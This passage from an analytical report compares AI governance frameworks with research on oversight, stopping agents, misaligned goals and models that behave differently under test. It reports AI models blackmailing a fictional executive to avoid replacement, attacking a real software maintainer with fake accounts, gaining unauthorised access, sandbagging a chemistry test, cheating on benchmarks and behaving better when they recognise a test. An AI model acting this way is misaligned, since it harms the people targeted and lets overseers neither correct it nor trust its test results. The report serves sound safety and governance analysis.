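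Even so, the pilot has more parts of a complete control than any of the frameworks, including a set number of reviews, targets, and consequences for missing them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. It also provides for sending data to outside auditors, vetted by the state, who can check the statistics. The agreement runs for 12 months and states that Utah isn't endorsing the technology.

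An earlier Utah pilot planned more reviews for a different task. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. By the same calculation, those reviews would probably reveal error rates as low as 1.2 and 0.3 per cent, respectively. The larger numbers make sense because drugs for chronic conditions can do more harm than an acne cream, though a doctor has already prescribed them at least once. Despite these safeguards, the state's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension in April, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

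### Using AI to help the reviewer

Physicians can at least judge an acne prescription, but a reviewer may be unable to judge 20,000 lines of code or an unfamiliar legal argument, however carefully they read. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to use AI to help people evaluate work they can't check alone. In one method, a model lists the weaknesses in another model's answer. In another, called debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them.

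Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models with access to a long story argued for opposing answers to a question about it, using quotations that software checked against the text. Human judges, who couldn't read the story, chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question and the possible answers.

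The result is encouraging, but the judges had difficulty because they hadn't seen the story, which they could easily have understood. A reviewer who lacks the expertise to follow the argument has a harder problem, and verified quotations may not solve it. The assisting model may also make the same mistake as the model it criticises, particularly if both come from the same developer.

The warranty department could use a simple version. For each disputed claim, one model would make the best case for paying and another for refusing, and both would have to cite clauses and dates that software can look up. The employee would then see the argument that a single draft leaves out, which is the kind of omission people are worst at noticing. The department could plant errors to test whether employees decide better with the two arguments than with one draft.

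No control in the five texts compared above requires anything like this. The Generative AI Profile (Autio et al.) mentions "human oversight and automated evaluation" together as separate ways to assess output, but doesn't suggest that one should support the other. Some products already use a second model for a related purpose. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, a model decides which actions may go ahead without a person's approval. In Anthropic's own tests, that model missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted. Auto mode relieves approval fatigue, but it replaces the person's judgement on the actions it allows instead of improving that judgement.

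### Stopping a system

If review fails, the company needs to be able to stop the system. Frameworks are clearer about this than about review. The AI RMF's Manage function calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for switching off a system whose behavior is inconsistent with its intended use. The Generative AI Profile adds protocols for deactivating systems and a plan for halting any whose risk is unacceptable. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, and that the system halt in a safe state.

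The last condition is important for agents. If someone stops the manufacturer's assistant while it is paying 50 refunds, the company has to know which customers have been paid and who will deal with the rest. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, treats this as a transfer of control that takes time and has costs. NIST also suggests testing fallback arrangements, which may include doing the work by hand. Autio and colleagues list users' emotional attachment among the factors to consider before retiring a system. An ordinary software plan would overlook this obstacle.

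These texts treat stopping a system as a matter of engineering and responsibility. Safety researchers have also studied whether models resist being stopped, and in experiments some have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The frameworks have no control for this. When NIST wrote the profile in 2024, it covered only risks that already had evidence behind them and excluded speculative risks from more advanced systems. That was defensible then, but the profile hasn't been updated to reflect later results.

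Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code requires models to accept shutdown and to abandon any task they can't complete within the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it was published, so it describes what the company wants but gives customers no evidence of how a current model behaves.

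A stop command sent as a message in an agent's conversation works only if the agent obeys it. A deployer can stop the agent without its cooperation by cancelling its passwords and ending its process on the server, as long as the agent has no permission to create new passwords, start copies of itself or edit the software that stops it. An inspector can check those permissions in the same way as the limits that protect against prompt injection.

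The company should also rehearse the stop while the agent is busy with a harmless task. Suppose the agent takes ten actions a minute, and the employee who notices a problem needs six minutes to reach the one manager allowed to stop it. The agent will have taken 60 more actions by then, even if the stop button works. Giving that employee the authority to press the button would remove most of the delay.

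## Misaligned goals

Prompt injection and poisoning start with an attacker, but researchers have also found models acting against their instructions when nobody attacked them. Framework writers have handled this finding less consistently than any of the security findings. NIST listed misaligned goals as a risk in an April 2024 draft and removed them three months later. OWASP kept the subject but shifted its definition towards compromised agents. Security agencies now mostly advise companies to limit what an agent can do. That helps whatever the cause of the misbehaviour, but an agent can still do a lot of harm with only the access its job requires.

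### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, the model handled email for a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read showed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to act on this information.

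Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched the models' instructions. In variations of the set-up, either a conflict over goals or the threat of replacement could be enough to cause misbehaviour. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

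Lynch and colleagues wrote the scenario so that the model had few other ways to protect its goal, and they put the compromising emails where it was certain to read them, so these percentages don't estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail someone. Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use at the time. But the experiment does show that a prohibition in a model's instructions is not a dependable control, and that the instructions, which a deployer usually writes, can contribute to the behavior.

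### A real target

In July 2026, a model acted against a real person, unlike in Anthropic's experiment, where the people were invented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber-security test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted. In its own assessment that October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

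AISI replayed the scenario to look for the cause. The model might have mistaken the project for part of the exercise, but telling it that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so it could recognise the harm but attacked anyway. A deployer who responds to such an incident by explaining the rules more clearly may therefore not address its cause.

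Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

Few companies would give an agent open internet access and also switch off its cyber safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to ordinary office use. For offices, the fake accounts are more worrying than the malicious code, because many office agents have a web browser and creating an account takes little more than that.

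### Which training carries over

Training can reduce this behaviour, but some kinds work only in situations like those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models and a test of fictional dilemmas like the blackmail scenario.

Training a model on cases that resemble the test and in which the AI behaves well cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to 3 per cent. However, training on cases close to the test didn't produce matching gains in separate audits of the model's behaviour, so the model had probably learned little beyond how to handle that type of scenario.

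Another training set used different situations, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The AI has no goal at stake and nobody threatens to replace it. This training cut the model's misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

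By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That is a large improvement on the earlier blackmail rate of 96 per cent, but the AISI incident two months later is a reason not to read too much into one fictional scenario. Even in that scenario, a model that blackmails nobody in 100 runs could have a true blackmail rate as high as 3 per cent.

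A customer comparing suppliers therefore needs to know what each developer trained on as well as the score. A developer that trained on close copies of the test could report the same zero as one that trained on quite different material, but only the second would have shown that good behaviour carries over. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why outsiders can't tell whether it does by inspecting how the model was built. Developers shape a model through several layers of training and safeguards, and each layer makes it harder to identify why the model behaves as it does. Models are also open-ended by design, so no list of test questions covers everything users will ask of them.

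### What NIST removed

NIST published its draft Generative AI Profile on 29 April 2024. Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024) reproduces the draft's twelve risks. One of them, Human-AI Configuration, covered both people's errors, such as relying too much on a system, and two faults in the AI: "misalignment or misspecification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". It also covered abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by humans.

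In the final profile, published that July, Autio and colleagues kept the heading but rewrote the definition. It now covers arrangements that lead "the human" to treat an AI system inappropriately as a person, avoid it without good reason, rely on it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. They dropped both faults in the AI, so every problem listed now happens to the person. They also removed the phrase about abuse and misuse from the definition, but kept it in the profile's general discussion of where risks come from.

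Little about misaligned goals remains in the final text. The string "misalign" occurs once, in an appendix that lists "misalignment between systems and users" among the problems that acceptable-use policies can help to reduce. The string "decept" occurs only in the list of references. Forms of "deceive" appear in the body, but in passages about invented facts and about attempts to fool the tools that trace where content came from. Four of the suggested actions mention "alignment", but none of them is about a model acting against its instructions. They refer to alignment with a system's intended purpose, the values of society, laws such as those on breach reporting, or geopolitics.

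This reference classifies misaligned goals as "named only" in the draft's definition and "absent" in the final text, except for that one phrase in the appendix.

### The request for a separate category

Between the two versions, NIST received a comment on this point from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (1 June 2024), MIRI's staff asked NIST to move misalignment out of Human-AI Configuration and into its own category. They argued that misalignment needs its own measurements and precautions, and that it can arise independently of how people interact with the system.

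MIRI proposed leaving four things under the old heading: aversion to algorithms, automation bias or over-reliance, inappropriate anthropomorphism, and emotional entanglement. NIST's final definition has the same four, but NIST did not add the new category that was supposed to hold everything else. Other commenters may also have asked NIST to narrow the old category, so the match doesn't establish that MIRI caused the change.

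The suggested actions are better evidence that NIST used the comment. Several of MIRI's proposals reappear in the final profile, some almost word for word, and the small differences are all in the same direction.

| What MIRI proposed | NIST's final action | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for deactivating a system when necessary, even when there are strong incentives not to | GV-1.7-001 | The incentives are gone |
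| A warning when a system enters a new domain, for example because it has gained new information or capabilities | MP-4.1-008 | The warning remains, but not the example |
| Regular review of guardrails, including the original reasons for thinking the system safe | MS-2.5-006 | Almost nothing |
| Regular checks that "security and safety measures" still work | MS-2.7-009 | Only "security measures" remain |
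| Regular evaluation of a system's "ability to circumvent" its safeguards | MS-2.6-007 | NIST asks about the system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention" |

The last row matters most. MIRI wanted companies to find out whether the AI can get around its safeguards, but most readers will take NIST's version to be about people getting around them with jailbreaks. NIST labelled this action with two risks, information security and access to knowledge about weapons, both of which suggest misuse by people. A company could carry out this action every quarter with a list of known jailbreaks and never check what the model does when nobody is attacking it.

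Other proposals have no close counterpart in the final text. MIRI suggested testing whether a system can evade or manipulate its evaluations, running red-team exercises in which the system acts as the adversary, and measuring whether operators understand what the system is doing. It also wanted developers of systems that could cause large-scale harm to make a positive case for safety before continuing.

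NIST's heavy cuts to the whole document may explain part of the loss. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* (2024) reports more than 400 possible actions in the draft, and the final profile has 212. The profile's working group had also focused on other subjects, and NIST had limited the profile to risks with existing evidence. MIRI conceded in its comment that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous, and that the risks "may seem speculative", which made misalignment easier to leave out.

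But the evidence rule doesn't justify removing everything. Researchers had already measured sycophancy, which MIRI gave as an example of misalignment in existing models. The profile's reference list includes a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader under pressure, traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. NIST could have kept the ten or so words already in the draft, even if it reasonably thought one simulation was too little evidence for a risk category. Companies working through the list would then at least have had to consider the subject.

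### From deceptive behaviour to rogue agents

In February 2025, before its ranked list for agents, OWASP published *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, a list of 15 threats. The seventh, "Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors", describes agents that carry out harmful or forbidden actions and use deceptive responses to reach their objectives. Two of its examples require no attacker. In one, an agent persuades a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software) by pretending to have poor eyesight. In the other, an agent interferes with its own system to prevent a shutdown.

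OWASP's proposed measures included training models to recognise and refuse harmful tasks, requiring a person to confirm risky actions, keeping logs, and checking whether an agent behaves consistently. Training is mainly a developer's job, so the list was for developers as well as the enterprises that buy from them.

The ranked list of December 2025 has no entry named "Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors". Its nearest successor is the tenth and last entry, Rogue Agents (ASI10), which OWASP defines as "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. An agent that misbehaves because of its training fits neither adjective well. No one has compromised it, and "malicious" suggests somebody built it to do harm. The new definition is closer to a separate threat on the earlier list, which covered malicious or compromised agents in multi-agent systems,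 than to "Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors".

The emphasis did move, but the rest of the entry is broader than its opening and still covers uncompromised agents. OWASP explains that an attack can start the deviation, but that ASI10 is about the loss of control that follows, whatever the cause. The entry also covers reward hacking, with the example of an agent that has to reduce cloud-computing costs and finds that deleting backups works best. A security team will miss this coverage of misalignment if it copies only the definition into a risk register, which is probably more common than reading the whole entry.

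The measures changed along with the definition. ASI10 relies on isolating agents, comparing their behaviour with an expected pattern, keeping tamper-resistant logs, and being able to cut off an agent's credentials quickly. An inspector can check all of these, but they operate outside the model, and ASI10 drops the earlier advice about training the model to refuse. It therefore narrows the finding to controls that limit the damage without addressing the cause.

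None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions misalignment. A certified company could address it through the general controls on intended use, monitoring and event logs, but an auditor has no reason to ask about it unless the company identifies it in its own risk assessment. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025) names "rogue actions" as a main risk of agents and lists misalignment as one cause, alongside prompt injection. In its example, an agent asked to email Mike about a project picks the wrong Mike, a misunderstanding that a clearer request would prevent. In the AISI replays, by contrast, clearer information about the target made no difference. A company that learned the term from Google would therefore think the problem much milder than one that learned it from Anthropic.

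### Incidents that nobody instructed

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) gives the clearest official description of the problem. It comes from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency responsible for defending civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI systems do not act as their operators intended or authorised.

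Its central term is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies or security measures that set the limits of its task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions. A footnote adds that actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. There is also a term for a near-miss, where an incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent but didn't happen.

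The October practices treat the AI system as the source of a security incident, whereas it is usually treated as the target. In a 2024 CISA exercise reported by SecurityWeek, the incidents threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a NIST presentation from May 2026 (Nelson, 2026), lists "victim or target" first among the roles AI can play in an incident. The three agencies point out that the harm need not involve computers at all, since an agent could move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

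The definition is more practical than the word "misalignment" because nobody has to decide what a model's goals are, or whether it has any. Investigators only need to establish what the agent did, who told it to, and what limits applied. The blackmail in Anthropic's experiment would qualify if it happened in a real company. The AISI incident probably would too, provided that attacking an outside project was beyond the scope of the test. An email to the wrong Mike usually would not, because it is an error in carrying out an instruction and rarely compromises a safeguard.

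Showing that nobody gave an instruction can be difficult, though. Suppose the manufacturer's warranty assistant sends a customer's file to a stranger. If an incoming email contained hidden instructions, this was prompt injection, and the company should change how the assistant handles outside text. If it didn't, the company has a control incident, and should question the developer and perhaps stop using the model. The action log looks the same in both cases, so the company can tell them apart only if it kept everything the assistant read. Many companies record only what their systems did.

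The document is also of limited use to ordinary companies because it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies add only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. Another limit is that the word "significant" has no fixed meaning yet. The agencies tell organisations to set up their own severity scores, and list such scores among the areas for future work.

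Even so, only this text, of those compared here, defines the risk as the researchers found it and attaches measures that someone can check. For developers, it comes close to turning the research finding into a control. A deployer that follows only NIST's Generative AI Profile would not learn about the risk.

### Limiting access in place of changing the model

The October practices define the problem by what the agent does on its own, but most of the technical measures in them would be familiar to any security team. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend the following, among others:

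- limiting an agent's access to what its task needs
- running it on infrastructure that is used once and then discarded
- allowing network connections only to an approved list of destinations, through a monitored gateway
- restricting the ways in which an agent could copy model weights or keep itself running
- building a way to block or terminate it quickly

All of these are forms of containment, which limits what an agent can reach and do without trying to change what it is inclined to do. The only practice in this group that addresses the agent directly is giving it clear instructions about the task and its limits. Instructions achieved little in the experiments, so it makes sense that the agencies didn't rely on them alone.

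A strict list of approved destinations that excluded the site hosting the project would probably have prevented the AISI incident. The agencies also advise organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in a security set-up. Conventional office software doesn't search for a misconfigured server to finish its task, so a permission that has been harmless for years may become harmful once an agent has it.

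Two sets of guidance for a wider audience take the same approach. In May 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published guidance on adopting agents. They advise organisations to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance in August that also relies on containment. Both sets of guidance focus on restricting the agent, while the research focuses on aligning the model. A company can therefore follow all the advice without asking whether its chosen model tends to act against instructions.

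Containment has advantages for agencies that write for thousands of different organisations. A company can limit the damage from a failure without knowing what will cause it. Containment also leaves evidence for an auditor and doesn't depend on research into models' goals, which is still changing quickly.

### Can deployers leave alignment to developers?

These texts suggest a reasonable defence of the frameworks. A deployer can't retrain a rented model. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* all require expertise that hardly any manufacturer, bank or hospital has, as well as access to the model's weights. A control that nobody in the company can carry out wastes an auditor's time and may give false comfort. On this view, developers should work on alignment, deployers should limit access, and a framework for deployers should leave alignment out.

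Much of this argument is right. No framework should require a company that rents a model to "ensure alignment", and permission limits are the most useful single measure such a company has. But the argument depends on some false assumptions.

Controls designed to stop attackers may not work as well against a misaligned agent. Anthropic's fictional email agent could read private messages and send new ones, but it didn't need text from any outsider to commit blackmail. It therefore had only two of the three abilities in Meta's Rule of Two and would have complied with the rule. The table compares the effect of several controls on the manufacturer's warranty assistant.

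| Control | Against an outside attacker | Against a misaligned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accept email only from approved senders | Blocks most injected instructions | Has no effect, because the behaviour doesn't start with an email |
| Remove access to customer files | Leaves the attacker little to steal | Prevents misuse of the files, but the assistant can still mislead customers |
| Approved list of network destinations | Makes it hard to send data out | Keeps the assistant away from outside systems, but not from harm inside the approved ones |
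| An employee sends every message | Catches odd recipients and requests | Catches obvious threats, but often not a plausible letter with the wrong conclusion |
| Cancel passwords and end the process | Stops the attack once someone notices | Stops the behaviour once someone notices, which may take much longer |

Containment stops an agent from going outside its job but can't ensure that it does the job honestly. The hardest cases involve no unusual access. Suppose the manufacturer tells the assistant to keep refund costs down, and it starts rejecting valid claims with well-written explanations. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in its permissions or network logs, because reading claims and writing letters is its job.

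The defence also wrongly assumes that deployers have no influence over the cause. In Anthropic's experiments, one trigger for misbehaviour was conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, and deployers assign goals whenever they write standing instructions. "Keep refund costs down" is riskier than "apply the warranty terms, and pass doubtful claims to an employee". A company could have someone review its instructions for targets that an agent might reach by cheating, and an auditor could check that the review took place. None of the frameworks compared here lists such a review as a control. The October practices come closest by advising clear task limits, but an agent can stay within those limits and still cheat to reach a target.

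The first section of this reference described an omission as harmless if the developer acts and the deployer has some way of knowing it. Autio and colleagues suggest actions that could help deployers check. These include reviewing the system cards of third-party models, which are developers' reports on a model's behaviour and testing, and adding contract clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's processes or that require notice of serious incidents. None of these actions mentions misalignment. A purchasing department that follows them will ask about privacy, copyright and security, but could buy a model with a poor record of following instructions because nobody thought to request the test results.

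A deployer would need to ask only a few additional questions: how the model behaved in tests where its instructions conflicted with someone's interests, whether the developer trained it on cases similar to those tests, what separate audits found, and whether the developer will report control incidents that happen during its own testing. The deployer can't improve the answers, but it can choose a different supplier or give the model less access.

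Containment may also become harder to get right. AISI specializes in testing advanced models, yet a model it was testing reached a real project. An ordinary company has less expertise and usually stronger commercial reasons to connect its agents to more systems. As models get better at finding security gaps, the same set-up offers less protection, so a company that relies on containment alone has to keep improving it. Every containment measure is more effective if the model is less inclined to look for gaps.

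Deployers can test for some misalignment without modifying the model. The manufacturer could give its assistant 200 old claims, 100 of them clearly valid, in a copy of the system that sends no letters. It would run the claims once with neutral instructions and once with a target for reducing refunds. If the assistant rejects two valid claims in the first run and 15 in the second, the company has learned that this model will reject valid claims to meet a target, and it can remove the target before it affects customers. The test takes an employee about a day, and the company can repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model.

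## Models that behave differently under test

The test with 200 old warranty claims relies on the assistant treating a claim in a copy of the system as it would treat a real one. Framework writers often rely on this too, since testing and auditing was the largest group of measures in Saeri and colleagues' count. But researchers have found that models can often tell a test from real work, and that some behave better when they do. Models have also deliberately scored badly on tests, or cheated to score well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

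### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien writes that a model could use this ability to underperform on tests of its capabilities or to appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models and people how likely each one was to be a test. The score is the chance that a judge rates a random test as more test-like than a random example of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary conversations. However, the researchers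 asked directly whether each example was a test, and a model that can answer that question may not consider it while working.

In one variation of their blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that believing it was in a test caused the restraint, because something else about a run could have affected both. Later in 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a causal link by altering what models wrote about being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when the researchers removed such mentions.

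But a model that believes it is in a test isn't always more careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from the AISI incident, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber-security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the simulation and they were on the open internet. Companies therefore need to contain an agent as carefully during tests as in normal use.

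### Scoring badly on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, matters because people relax restrictions on systems that seem incapable. A developer may release a model with fewer safeguards if the model does poorly on a test of weapons knowledge, and a company may give an agent access to a server because it failed to break into one during a test.

Schoen and colleagues published an example in which OpenAI's o3 read that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent on a chemistry test. It then planned to answer only about four of the ten questions correctly. One transcript from an artificial scenario shows that a model can do this, but not how often it happens.

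In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues, mainly at AISI, studied whether testers would notice a model underperforming. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Looking at answers alone failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising, but the first team had trained models to behave in ways that misled some of those methods.

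Further training worked better, and the sandbagging models performed at their full ability after training on a single correct demonstration of the task. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method also requires training access, which a company that rents its model may not have.

### Scoring well by cheating

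Reward hacking, by contrast, raises a model's score on a test of ability above its actual skill. When this happens in an evaluation, NIST calls it cheating, meaning that the model exploits a difference between what the test is supposed to measure and how it actually works.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures how often models cheat on programming tasks. It alters the tasks' automatic checks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might set a warranty period of 24 months while the check accepts only 25. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. More capable models generally cheated more, as NIST notes.

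NIST has also found cheating in its own tests. One of them, Cybench, has 40 security tasks in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 used a solution from the internet, one in which o3 did, and none among nine other models. NIST also describes a case in which models' performance fell by about 15 per cent after the testing company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks.

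A company that picks a supplier by its benchmark score could choose one whose agent scored higher by cheating. Suppose one coding agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, and another solves 52 honestly and looks up the answers to 12 more. The second scores higher, 64 to 60, but it will do worse on the company's own code, which has no published answers. Agents can also learn to cheat from one another, which a later section covers.

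### How a pass rate misleads

Suppose the manufacturer's assistant rejects 4 per cent of valid claims when it does not detect a test, but only 0.2 per cent when it does. If it detects a share *q* of the tests, the measured rejection rate is *q* × 0.2% + (1 − *q*) × 4%. The table shows the result for 500 valid test claims. The assistant passes if it rejects at most ten.

| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate of wrong rejections | Rate in use | Chance of passing |
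|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 4% | About 1% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 4% | About 52% |
| 80% | 0.96% | 4% | About 99% |
| 95% | 0.39% | 4% | Over 99.9% |

At 80 per cent recognition, the test would lead the manufacturer to expect 96 wrong rejections in every 10,000 valid claims, when the real number would be 400. Testing 50,000 claims of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 400.

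Comparisons between versions can mislead in the same way. If an update raised the share of tests a model recognises from 50 to 95 per cent and changed nothing else, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall by more than four-fifths, but customers would see no improvement. Better test recognition may partly explain why newer Claude models appear to improve in AISI's replays.

The calculation assumes that the assistant never mistakes real work for a test. If it made that mistake on one claim in ten, the rate in use would be 3.62 per cent, still almost four times the rate measured when it recognises 80 per cent of tests. These figures are illustrative. A company usually can't find out what share of tests its model recognises, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

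### What the frameworks ask of a test

NIST deals with part of the problem in the Measure function of its AI RMF. In separate items, it asks companies to demonstrate a system's performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", monitor the system in production, record the risks they cannot measure, and evaluate whether their testing methods work. In the Generative AI Profile, Autio and colleagues warn that results from laboratory conditions and benchmarks may not carry over to the real world.

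An auditor can check whether a test used the same instructions, documents and tools as the live system. But a model may still detect signs of a test that a person would miss, and a company could follow the item on performance without checking for this. The item therefore narrows the finding on evaluation awareness to a requirement for realistic tests.

NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is more specific about method. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, and is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)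 responded with findings on the reliability of agents.

NIST's most direct response to cheating, *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (December 2025), recommends reading transcripts for signs of cheating, closing loopholes in the test, and giving the model clear rules about what it may do. Reading every transcript by hand would take too long, so NIST also uses AI tools to search them, as *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains. An inspector could ask for the transcripts, the reviewer's findings and the changes made to the test. These practices come close to adopting the research on reward hacking, although NIST calls them preliminary and wrote them for people who run or design evaluations.

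NIST has since worked on several related projects:

- A second draft, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes. The comment period that NIST (2026) set for it ended on 6 October. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, the draft discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target.
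- A testing programme keeps its test data secret from the models, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secret data stops a model from memorising the answers or looking them up, but the model may still recognise that it is in a test.
- A draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November concerns uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do. Comments are open until 22 February.

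ISO's 2020 technical report on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, already defined reward hacking as an agent maximising its reward at the expense of the original objective. Technical reports give guidance but set no requirements. A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), applies ISO's general software testing standards to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose its tests, so an auditor could accept a benchmark score even if nobody had checked for cheating. NIST's *Outline* of a proposal for a new AI testing standard leaves specific methods to an appendix, partly because some of them are immature.

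The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers automated evaluations but not how to interpret their results. It also excludes tests of agents, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for those (NAAIMES, 2026). These limits are reasonable for a first document, but a company still has to work out whether a good result will hold in use.

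### Different activities called red teaming

Many frameworks recommend red teaming as well as standard tests, but "red teaming" covers several kinds of work. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, treat it mainly as simulated attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. They caution that the rate can change from one session to the next and depends on whether the attacks suit the application. For example, a banking chatbot's score on general jailbreaks may be a poor guide to how it handles fraudulent transfers.

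The Generative AI Profile (Autio et al.) uses the term more broadly. Its red teams can include members of the public as well as specialists, and can look for harmful or discriminatory output that an ordinary user might encounter. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) extends red teaming to the whole application, including its infrastructure and runtime behaviour. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) is closer to a catalogue of test procedures for applications, models, infrastructure and data.

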